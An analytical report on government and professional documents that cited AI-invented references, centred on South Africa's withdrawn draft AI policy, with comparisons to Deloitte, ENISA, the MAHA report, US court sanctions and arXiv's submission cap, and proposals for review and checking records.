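The 57-hour budget for the example draft assumes that somebody does the checking. In 2025 and 2026, several governments published long documents that cited studies that did not exist. Looking up the references would have shown this within hours or days. The record of how this happens is unusually full for South Africa, where a draft national policy on artificial intelligence got past a government department, a minister and the Cabinet before an outside group looked at its sources.

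### Sixteen days in April

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote the draft, which proposed several new public bodies, including a national AI commission and an AI ombudsperson. Cabinet approved it for public comment on 25 March 2026, in a decision combined with a special sitting on 1 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The government published it on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond. It had 86 pages and 67 references, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

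Article One, which campaigns for public participation in government, exposed the false references after asking the minister, Solly Malatsi, for more time to comment on a long and technical policy. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, McCrindle, the group's director, describes learning a few days after that request that the reference list named a journal that doesn't exist. A closer look found six sources that seemed invented. When the minister's office replied that it could not commit to an extension, McCrindle wrote back about the six sources.

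That letter went out on 24 April, and the news site News24 reported the problem the next day. Editors of three real journals told News24 that they had never published the articles the policy cited, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1467* records that the department first said the discrepancies did not affect the draft's substance. Malatsi overruled that view and withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after it was published. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

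### Five chances to look

A month later, members of Parliament asked the department how the references had got through. The answers given at that hearing and afterwards cover most of the draft's route:

| Stage | Who could have checked | Why the errors got through |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and editing | The officials working on the text | They did not disclose that the editing involved ChatGPT |
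| Review in the department | Senior managers | The department had no system for verifying references or spotting undeclared AI use |
| Minister's office | Malatsi and his staff | They commented on the substance and took the references for granted |
| Cabinet | Ministers and the president | They probably relied on the department's review |
| Publication | The department, once more | It presented the draft as unfinished and open to correction |

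The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the hearing that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT. She also traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references came from that document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still going on. If they did, the drafters copied citations without opening the sources, a practice much older than chatbots. A rule requiring officials to declare their own use of AI would not catch a false reference that someone else had generated with AI.

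Malatsi told MPs that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reported. In an interview for *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), he said his office gave "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft on. But his staff "didn't interrogate the bibliography", according to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, because he assumed that people doing their jobs honestly would not rely on AI without declaring it.

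The over-trust here was in colleagues rather than in a machine. Malatsi didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT, so he had no reason to judge its reliability. He judged the references as if an official had looked up each one by hand.

iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* points out that President Cyril Ramaphosa and his ministers had also approved the draft. It is hard to blame them for not looking up journal articles, since they were deciding whether to consult the public on a policy that a department and a minister had already reviewed. The published notice, quoted by UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), called the draft a "work-in-progress" that would need extensive consultation with outside experts. So reviewers at each stage could assume that someone else had already checked the references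 or would check them later.

At three minutes per reference, the rate used for the example draft, checking that all 67 sources existed and had the right details would have taken 3 hours and 21 minutes, or about $200 of an analyst's time. Dividing the list among the five review stages would have taken about 40 minutes per stage. A reviewer who spent half an hour checking ten references picked at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six false ones. If a reviewer at each of the five stages had done this independently, the chance that at least one of them found a false reference would have been over 99%.

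Instead, the country lost about a year. The drafting team had until 30 November 2026 to give Malatsi a new version, and the department aimed to take it to Cabinet by March 2027, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. The World Bank, citing the withdrawal, left South Africa off its map of economies with a national AI strategy. The six references did not cause all of the delay, though. A panel of seven outside experts has been reviewing the policy's positions as well as its sources, and the new version may be better as a result.

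### Who found the errors elsewhere

South Africa had a second case within about a week. News24 found more than 100 invented references in a Department of Home Affairs white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. TechCentral (2026) reported that Cabinet had approved that document too.

The same thing had already happened with documents published by other governments. Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote two of them, one for Australia on enforcing the conditions attached to welfare payments and one for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on health service staffing. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports on current threats. In the United States, a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children.

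| Document | Errors found | Who found them | Time from publication | What the publisher changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 references | Article One and News24 | 15 days | Withdrew the whole draft |
| Deloitte for Australia | Non-existent works and a false court quotation | A university researcher | Under two months | References and a case summary |
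| Deloitte for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 4 citations in 526 pages | The Independent, a news site | About six months | A small number of citations |
| ENISA | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | University researchers | A few months | Some links |
| Make America Healthy Again | 7 of 522 cited studies | NOTUS, a news outlet | 7 days | Citations and formatting |

The Australian errors came to light because Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, happened to see a reference to a book attributed to a colleague in constitutional law. A generalist would have had to look the book up, but Rudge saw within seconds that the title lay outside the colleague's field. According to Paoli (2025), *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Rudge told the Associated Press that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret".

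The other discoveries took more work but no specialist knowledge. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany thought some passages in the ENISA reports sounded inconclusive, so they clicked on the links and found many of them dead, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. The Independent wrote to researchers whom the Newfoundland report named as authors. NOTUS reporters spent five days on the American report's 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. If two reporters worked eight-hour days, they had about nine minutes per citation, close to the eight minutes that the example budget allows for looking up one reference and comparing one claim with it.

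A quick spot check would probably have missed the problem in the American case. Ten citations picked at random would have had only a 13% chance of including one of the seven missing studies, compared with a 42% chance of including a wrong footnote in the ENISA report. To have a 95% chance of finding a missing study, a checker would have had to look up about 180 of the 522 citations, which takes nine hours at three minutes each. But the Washington Post found that dozens of the footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations (George, 2026, *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*). Anyone who knew about the marker could have found it with a text search in a few seconds.

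### "The findings are unaffected"

Most of the publishers treated the errors as presentation problems. A spokesman for the US health department referred to "minor citation and formatting errors" in the MAHA report, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). But some of the errors were substantive. NOTUS's original investigation, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, also found that the report misinterpreted some real studies.

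Deloitte said the corrections to both its reports left the findings unchanged. In Australia, it stood by the findings in early September 2025, before it had delivered the results of a review under its chief risk officer, and again when it sent the corrected report on 26 September. Documents that the Australian employment department (DEWR) released under freedom of information law show that in the review Deloitte corrected footnotes and the reference list, rewrote a faulty summary of a Federal Court case, tidied the prose and added a note on its use of AI to the methods section. The department asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed.

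One complaint described in the documents suggests that the problems went beyond false titles. An academic had complained to a journalist about Deloitte's use of an article by Terry Carney, a real author. Deloitte had given the article the wrong title and cited it in support of certain design principles for the welfare system. According to the complaint, the article in fact argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". Correcting the title would not settle whether the article supports the sentence that cites it.

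In Newfoundland, the invented studies supported claims about costs. The report stated that recruitment and retention incentives save money in the medium and long term, and cited a cost-effectiveness study by a team that included Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing. In The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, MacLeod said the team never did such a study and never had the financial data for one. The report also cited a non-existent study for its claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Four days after the story appeared, Deloitte said it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

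Deloitte may be right. The claim about incentives is plausible, and other studies may support it. But a recommendation can stay the same after its cited evidence is removed either because the writers had other evidence or because they reached it without using the evidence they cited. An office that is told the findings are unaffected can't tell from that which is true, so it should ask for the replacement source for each claim.

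Of these cases, Home Affairs had the strongest defence. The department argued that its white paper still reflected government policy, because the false references appeared only in a list at the end and nothing in the text relied on them. That is a fair argument about the policy, but it doesn't explain why the paper listed a hundred references at all, and the list made the paper look better researched than it was.

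### Errors that enter after the review

Officials and consultants all described AI use in supporting tasks such as editing and referencing. Jordan-Dyani told Parliament that ChatGPT helped edit the AI policy. Home Affairs believed that someone generated the white paper's references and attached them "after the fact", ITWeb reported. Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used AI to summarise a legal case for formatting purposes and to complete and format citations. Its Canadian firm said that AI did not write the Newfoundland report and only helped with a small number of citations.

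If these accounts are true, the AI mostly did finishing work, which a busy team does last and nobody expects to change the content. A manager who had carefully read an earlier version would have seen none of the errors. Each organisation also has an obvious interest in saying that AI tidied its footnotes rather than wrote its policy. Either way, a reviewer needs to check the final version, including anything added after the last full reading.

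The Australian case also shows that partial disclosure can mislead. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code, so it knew the project involved AI, but it did not know about the citations. When Deloitte first apologised, it blamed poor transcription, according to the department's letter, and did not mention AI.

False references also easily get past a reader who is only skimming. Several in the South African policy named real journals and real people, so even reading the list carefully is almost useless. The reviewer has to look the references up, and that is the step someone with 86 pages to read is most likely to skip.

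### Why outsiders mostly find false references

Invented references are the easiest errors to find and prove, so these cases don't show that they are the main problem in official documents. A reporter can show in one sentence that an article doesn't exist, and the journal's editor will confirm it. Showing that a policy leaves out an important group, or puts the burden on the wrong people, takes pages of argument, and the government can disagree. In Hennepin County v. HHS, the gaps in the evidence came out because the plaintiffs had lawyers and expert witnesses looking for them.

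Critics also faulted the substance of South Africa's draft. McCrindle's letter pointed out that the policy did not address jurisdiction over global technology companies, although Google and Meta were already arguing in a dispute with the country's information regulator that South African law did not apply to them. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, listed questions that the draft left open. The draft planned a code of conduct for "AI professionals" without settling who counts as one, and an insurance "superfund" for people harmed by AI without settling who would pay into it.

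These gaps would have remained even if all 67 references had been genuine. The critics also disagreed about what would make the policy sound. DLA Piper, which advises businesses, thought the draft focused too much on governing AI as a risk and too little on supporting it as an industry. McCrindle wanted a policy that could counter corporate power, and asked to see the submissions that Microsoft and Huawei had made on an earlier version. The minister did not withdraw the draft over this dispute, which no reporter could have settled with a search.

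These cases can't show how common false references are either, because journalists report the ones they find but not how many sound documents they checked. Research papers offer a rough comparison. The Next Web cites an analysis by the detection company GPTZero of more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It found over 100 invented citations in at least 53 papers, or about 1.3% of them, all of which had passed peer review by specialists. Conference papers are shorter than most policies, so the rate may not apply to government documents. The finding does suggest that expert reviewers are about as likely as ministers to skip the reference list.

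### A draft rule in twenty minutes

In the South African and Deloitte cases, staff used AI without telling the people responsible for the document. At the US Department of Transportation, the department's leaders pushed to use it. Citing department records and interviews with six staff members, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to have Google's Gemini draft federal regulations. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals.

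The department's main reason was speed. Writing a complex federal rule can take months or years, and its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted it to take 30 days to get from an idea to a complete draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. He told colleagues that Gemini should be able to produce a draft rule within 20 minutes. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. According to one staff member, the presenter also described most of the text in rules' introductions as "word salad".

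Staff objected that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One concluded that their job would become proofreading the machine's output. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The document that Gemini produced at the demonstration looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but some attendees noticed that it was incomplete, and one recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself.

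The remark about word salad is the weakest part of the department's case, because US agencies give their reasons for a regulation in its introduction, and courts judge the regulation by those reasons.

The 30-day target is easier to defend. A check like the one budgeted for the example draft takes 57 hours, about a week and a half of one person's time, so it would fit into 30 days even if a safety rule needed twice as long. Checking a large number of such drafts at once would not fit, and producing a large number seems to have been the aim. According to the meeting notes, Zerzan said "we want good enough" and "we're flooding the zone". The department had also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

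A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. But the plan may have been partly for show. One senior technology official in the administration called the department's claim to be leading a federal effort "very much a marketing thing", and a second also doubted it.

### More drafts than reviewers can read

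In such a flood, the number of missed errors grows faster than the number of drafts. Suppose an office's reviewers have 228 hours a month, enough to fully check four drafts like the example. Each draft gets 33 hours of checking for its references and claims. If each draft contains two errors, and each ten-hour pass catches 60% of the remaining errors, as assumed earlier, the reviewers miss about 0.4 errors a month across the four drafts.

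Now the office receives 20 drafts a month and the reviewers divide their time equally. Each draft gets 6.6 hours for references and claims, and reviewers miss an average of 1.1 of its two errors, or about 22 errors a month across all the drafts. The number of drafts has increased fivefold and the number of missed errors more than 50-fold, although the drafts are no less accurate and the reviewers work as hard as before. The real increase is probably smaller, because reviewers would have missed some hard errors even with four drafts. The office could instead check four drafts properly and send the other 16 back, but it would then have to tell 16 impatient colleagues to wait.

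Reviewers in industry describe this pressure in Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a commentary from Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. It draws on a panel discussion Tate and Yang held for business students and on conversations with organisations. It gives no sample size and doesn't explain how they chose whom to ask, so it offers testimony rather than a measurement of the pressure.

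In the workplaces Tate and Yang describe, someone who knows little about a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert for a "sanity check" that takes hours. The person who created a document used to do about 80% of the total work. Tate and Yang put that share at less than 20% now, with the reviewer doing the rest. Some reviewers cope by letting documents through.

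The reversal can happen without any increase in the reviewer's work. If a report once took 80 hours to write and 20 to review, and the writing now takes five hours, the same 20 hours of reviewing have gone from 20% of the total to 80%. Part of the rise must come from faster writing. The rest comes from having to rewrite reports by people who don't know the subject, and from the larger number of reports. Nobody in the article measured how much each contributes, but the distinction matters to a manager because better drafts would reduce the rewriting, while only more reviewers or fewer drafts would help with the volume.

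Managers may not see a need for either. One senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the goal was to use AI to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. A manager with a target like that can count finished reports immediately but can't count the errors that reviewers prevented.

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people who do check AI-written text also miss a lot. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients overlooked most of the errors planted in them. In South Africa, the reviewers never looked at the references. Telling them to look, and setting aside time for it, would probably have been enough there. It would have helped the doctors much less, because they had the text in front of them and misjudged it.

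### Where the next reviewers will come from

Tate and Yang also worry about the longer term. In the organisations they spoke with, expert reviewers burned out and often left, while junior colleagues were losing their jobs or never getting hired. An expert's replacement may have less experience, trust AI output more readily and sign it off faster. And if nobody hires juniors, it isn't clear who will become an expert.

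The worry depends on several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. Tate and Yang base their report of lost junior posts on conversations and give no figures. The staff losses at the Department of Transportation are well documented, but they came from the administration's cuts to the federal workforce, not from AI replacing beginners. Still, they show that an office can lose reviewers while speeding up its drafting.

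We can't test the prediction by counting today's reviewers, because a shortage would take years to appear. If it takes eight years to become a competent reviewer of housing policy, an office that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would have its usual number of reviewers until about 2034. By then AI checkers may have improved enough to do more of the work. An office that wants an earlier warning could plant errors in a few drafts each year and see whether newer staff catch as many as their predecessors did at the same stage.

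It is also uncertain whether juniors need to write drafts to learn to check them. They could learn by checking, starting with references. Checking references takes little knowledge of the subject and would have caught the errors in every case in this section. But learning this way might not teach juniors to notice omissions. Someone who has had to find the evidence for a housing policy knows where the gaps tend to be, and juniors may never learn this if they only compare sentences with sources.

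A shortage of experts can also arise without AI. At the hearing in May, MPs asked whether South Africa's government had the capability to lead policy in a field that changes as fast as AI. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi replied. He hoped that his officials would learn from the seven unpaid outside experts on the review panel.

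## Rules on who must check, disclose and answer for a draft

Somebody at each of the five stages of South Africa's review could have looked up the references, but apparently nobody in particular had that job. Rules meant to prevent such failures mostly take one of four forms:

| Rule | What it does to the verification gap | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors must disclose AI use | Warns readers that a check may be needed, but leaves the checking to them | Say nothing, or claim an exemption |
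| A named person must check | Makes one person or body find the hours | Sign without reading |
| Authors pay for escaped errors | Makes it more expensive to skip the check | Hope that nobody looks |
| Authors may submit only so many drafts | Leaves reviewers more hours for each draft | Submit through a colleague |

None of these rules makes the check itself any shorter. For the example draft it still takes 57 hours.

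### Labels for AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) confirms that the EU's recent amendments to the Act did not change that date. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that a later deadline, 2 December 2026, covers only the machine-readable marks that AI companies must add to their systems' output,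 and only for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

A region that publishes the example draft for consultation would have to label it or qualify for the exemption. The rule doesn't cover the draft while it circulates inside the office. The Commission's examples also exclude a consultant's compliance advice to a client, so the rule may not cover a consulting firm's report to a government until someone publishes it.

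The exemption's value depends on what counts as a review. The European Commission (2026) defines it as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and requires at least fact-checking. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. By that standard, a minister's office that comments on a policy's substance but never opens its references has probably not reviewed it. The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after sign-off, when a named person or body accepts responsibility for the document. This is a sensible rule, because errors entered several government reports during final editing.

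The guidelines are not binding, though, and governments have reasons not to follow them. A label costs nothing to print, but few governments will want one on a housing policy. Checking the example draft's facts takes 33 hours and costs $1,980, while skimming it for 20 minutes costs $20. The published document looks the same either way, because neither version carries a label. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission offers as a way to apply the rule, doesn't help much here. Signatories must name whoever is responsible and describe their staff and procedures for review, but they don't have to document the review of any particular text, so an inspector who suspects a nominal review may have no record to examine.

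The exemption probably rewards nominal review, at least until an authority starts asking for evidence. But it also makes someone legally responsible for the text and makes their contact details public. If everyone obeyed the rule, the label would also be useful to readers, because it would appear only on AI-written text that nobody had both checked and taken responsibility for.

Canada's rule applies earlier, when a government hires someone to write a report. iAfrica reported that the Canadian government changed its contract for requests for proposals after the faulty Deloitte report in Newfoundland. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government may assess the risks at any time before or after it awards the contract.

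The word "intended" weakens the disclosure rule, because a consultant who decides in the last week to have a chatbot tidy the footnotes didn't intend this when bidding. The invented references in Deloitte's Australian report came from an undeclared use like this. The right to assess risks after the contract is awarded is more useful, but only if the government has staff with time to use it. A good disclosure can at least help them decide where to begin. If the bidder plans to have AI complete the citations, for example, staff should spend the first three hours looking up the references.

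### Someone who has to do the checking

In the United States, much of the argument about responsibility concerns federal agencies that write regulations. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, derive four duties from the Administrative Procedure Act (the law at issue in the HHS case) and related rulings:

1. The agency has to explain its method. This includes how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the output and why it considers the results reliable.
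2. It has to reason through the problem itself. Approving a course of action that a model chose, for reasons that the model wrote, may not count.
3. It has to consider significant public comments. Courts have warned agencies against depending on "severely skewed" staff summaries, and a model's summaries could be skewed too.
4. It must not have a closed mind. An official can always be persuaded, but a model may be unable to question the premises of its instructions.

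Agencies already have to explain and defend the mathematical models they use, so the first duty would extend existing law only slightly. The fourth duty is the weakest, since Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has met the standard for proving a closed mind.

Ascher and Lewis contrast these duties with a plan from the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal, enough time to look up four of the example draft's 60 references. It allowed a hundredth of a second per public comment, or less than two minutes for 10,000 comments.

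They call their analysis provisional and accept that such rubber-stamping may never happen. A former general counsel of DOGE has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. The Environmental Protection Agency says people must supervise its use of AI to sort comments.

These duties fall on an agency, which can divide them among so many people that nobody does the work. Courts are stricter with lawyers, since whoever signs a filing is responsible for everything in it. But a signature doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the document, even when the signer is a judge. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case about teaching in Mississippi's public schools away from a federal judge. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the judge had issued an order that a law clerk drafted with AI. The order cited a non-existent appeal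 decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical" and said they didn't affect the reasoning. The appeals court disagreed and cancelled the judge's injunction.

A rule that names a checker should therefore also give that person enough time to check. An official who is responsible for the example draft but has only one afternoon can check about a fifteenth of what the budget covers, and will be under pressure to sign the draft anyway.

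### Courts and invented cases

Penalties give authors a reason to check longer, because they make an undetected error worse for the person who could have prevented it. Courts have tried penalties more often than anyone else. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a case that doesn't exist. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

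The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, from June 2023. Two lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, then defended them and gave the court supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mostly for how they behaved after the problem was discovered.

By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed its contents. Charlotin has suggested that growth has reached a plateau. The total is still rising, but the pace does look flat:

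| Date | Decisions listed | New entries per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 5 September 2026 | 2,022 | 5.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.6 |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the first count and reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. That is fewer than two a day, so the pace roughly tripled in early 2026 and then stopped rising.

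Most penalties are modest. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 158 record a sum of money, which can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The median was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction.

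Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends half an hour, worth $150, looking up the ten cases in a brief. If courts caught every invented case and charged $3,000 for it, the check would pay for itself when more than one brief in 20 contained one. If only about a quarter of those caught had to pay, as in the database, the threshold would be one brief in five. A careful lawyer's error rate is probably far below that, so the money alone is a weak reason to check, and the loss of reputation is a better one. Charlotin told AFP that the credibility of a lawyer who is caught is "in tatters", although some still win because they were right on the merits.

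### What might explain the plateau

Fear of sanctions fits the timing only loosely. ComplexDiscovery reported that penalties jumped in March 2026, when the Oregon order and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court came within weeks of each other. The pace of new entries hardly changed in the following months, though decisions lag behind filings, so an effect may appear later. Sanctions also can't explain much about the 885 American entries involving people who represent themselves, since they have no licence to lose.

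If sanctions were working, entries involving lawyers should have grown more slowly than the rest, and they did, but only a little. Between the end of 2025 and October 2026, American entries involving lawyers grew 2.6-fold, while the whole database grew 3.1-fold. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on decision dates and the second on the dates Charlotin listed the entries.

The number of invented cases judges see could level off because tools improve, even if no one becomes more careful. If twice as many filings use AI and each is half as likely to contain an invented case, the number stays the same. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools made for lawyers, and lawyers have since got into trouble using such tools.

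Awareness of invented cases makes authors more careful, but it also makes opponents and judges more likely to look for them. Judges may also have stopped remarking on every one they find, in which case the count would level off even if the problem were growing.

Better tools combined with wider use seem the most likely explanation, but nobody can test this without knowing how many filings use AI and how many invented cases go unnoticed. A proposal in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) would require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office, which would provide part of this data.

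### What policy offices can borrow from the courts

Courts have an advantage over most policy offices because every filing has an opponent who gains by finding mistakes. Opponents still miss some. In September 2025 a US court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the inventions either, the ABA Journal reported. Opponents who do notice can sometimes recover the cost. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an order for a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time the other side had spent dealing with AI fabrications. Members of the public who find false references in a government policy aren't paid for their time.

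Courts are also stricter about corrections. In the Oregon case, the lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported. The judge said this was a cover-up, not a correction. Several publishers of faulty government reports did much the same when they replaced the references and said the findings were unaffected. An office could adopt the court's standard and require authors to remove any claim whose source has been removed, unless they supply another source.

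Another proposal in *Lawyer Ex Machina*, from Shay Elbaum, is that anyone who cites an unpublished case should have to attach a copy, which would shorten the check. For the example draft, the equivalent would be an exact quotation and page number for each of the 120 cited claims. If that cut the time to check each claim against its source from five minutes to two, it would save six hours. The checker would still have to confirm that each quotation is real, because a chatbot can also invent the copy, as one did in Mata v. Avianca.

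### Two papers a month

Volunteer moderators screen papers before they appear on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post work before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and using up the moderators' time, which could delay good papers for days or weeks.

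Since 1 October, nobody may submit more than two papers a month to arXiv. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The Insider explains that rejected papers count towards the limit because they take up moderators' time too. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, and the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that members of large collaborations can therefore take turns uploading.

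Submissions still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose only 1.1%. At the previous two years' average growth rate, it would have risen by nearly 3%. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed submissions. The total is also a poor test of the cap, which limits each person's submissions, not the number of people who submit, and was meant to stop a few authors from taking most of the moderators' time. The number of papers from those authors would be a better measure.

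In May, arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as a chatbot's leftover remarks. Maruccia reports that after the ban, their work must pass peer review before arXiv will accept it.

An office that copies the cap should base it on how many drafts its reviewers have time to check. If ten colleagues may each submit two drafts a month, an office that can fully check only four could receive 20. Limiting the whole office to four a month would let reviewers check each draft fully, but somebody would have to choose the four, and a good draft might have to wait.

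A limit on length might be less burdensome. The Romanian report *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță* quotes the president of the Law Society of England and Wales as saying that AI can turn court documents that need only a few pages into dozens. A page limit that cut a policy from 200 claims to 100 would roughly halve the fact-checking time, which could save the reviewers in the example 16 hours.

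### What a checking record contains

All four kinds of rule would work better if reviewers wrote down what they did. The record should identify the exact version they checked, since later edits can undo the check, and state what AI did in both the drafting and the checking. It should also list what was checked, by whom, for how long, against which sources, and what was not checked. For the example draft, a one-page summary might look like this:

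| Part of the check | Who and how long | Compared with | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 references exist and have the right details | Analyst, 3 hours | Library catalogues and publishers' sites | Two council reports that nobody could find |
| 120 cited claims | Same analyst, 10 hours | The cited pages | Nine claims with sources behind a paywall |
| 80 uncited claims | Housing economist, 20 hours | Official statistics and recent reviews | Six claims about eviction law |
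| Omissions | Two reviewers working separately, 8 hours | A list from the mandate, earlier policies and tenants' groups | Research in other languages |
| 24 recommendations | One reviewer each from housing and finance, 16 hours | The mandate and housing law | Three contested choices, sent to the council |

The list of verdicts should come after this page, with the reason and source for each. The reviewers have to write this list anyway, and they should leave errors on it even after correcting them. After a few drafts, the lists will give the office a rough idea of its drafting system's error rate, which it needs to decide how long to spend checking the next draft.

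The last column is the most useful to whoever signs, but it is also the one an office will most want to leave out, because it gives critics a list of weak points. A minister who reads "eviction law: not checked" can send six claims to a lawyer, who would need an hour and a half to check them at the rate used for uncited claims. The office has to write the record before it publishes the policy, because a court reviewing the policy will look at the reasons given at the time.

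A detailed record also makes it easier to expose a review that wasn't really done. If the analyst marked every cited claim as supported without opening a source, someone who rechecks ten random claims will probably find at least one that fails, provided bad citations are as common as in the 2025 studies.
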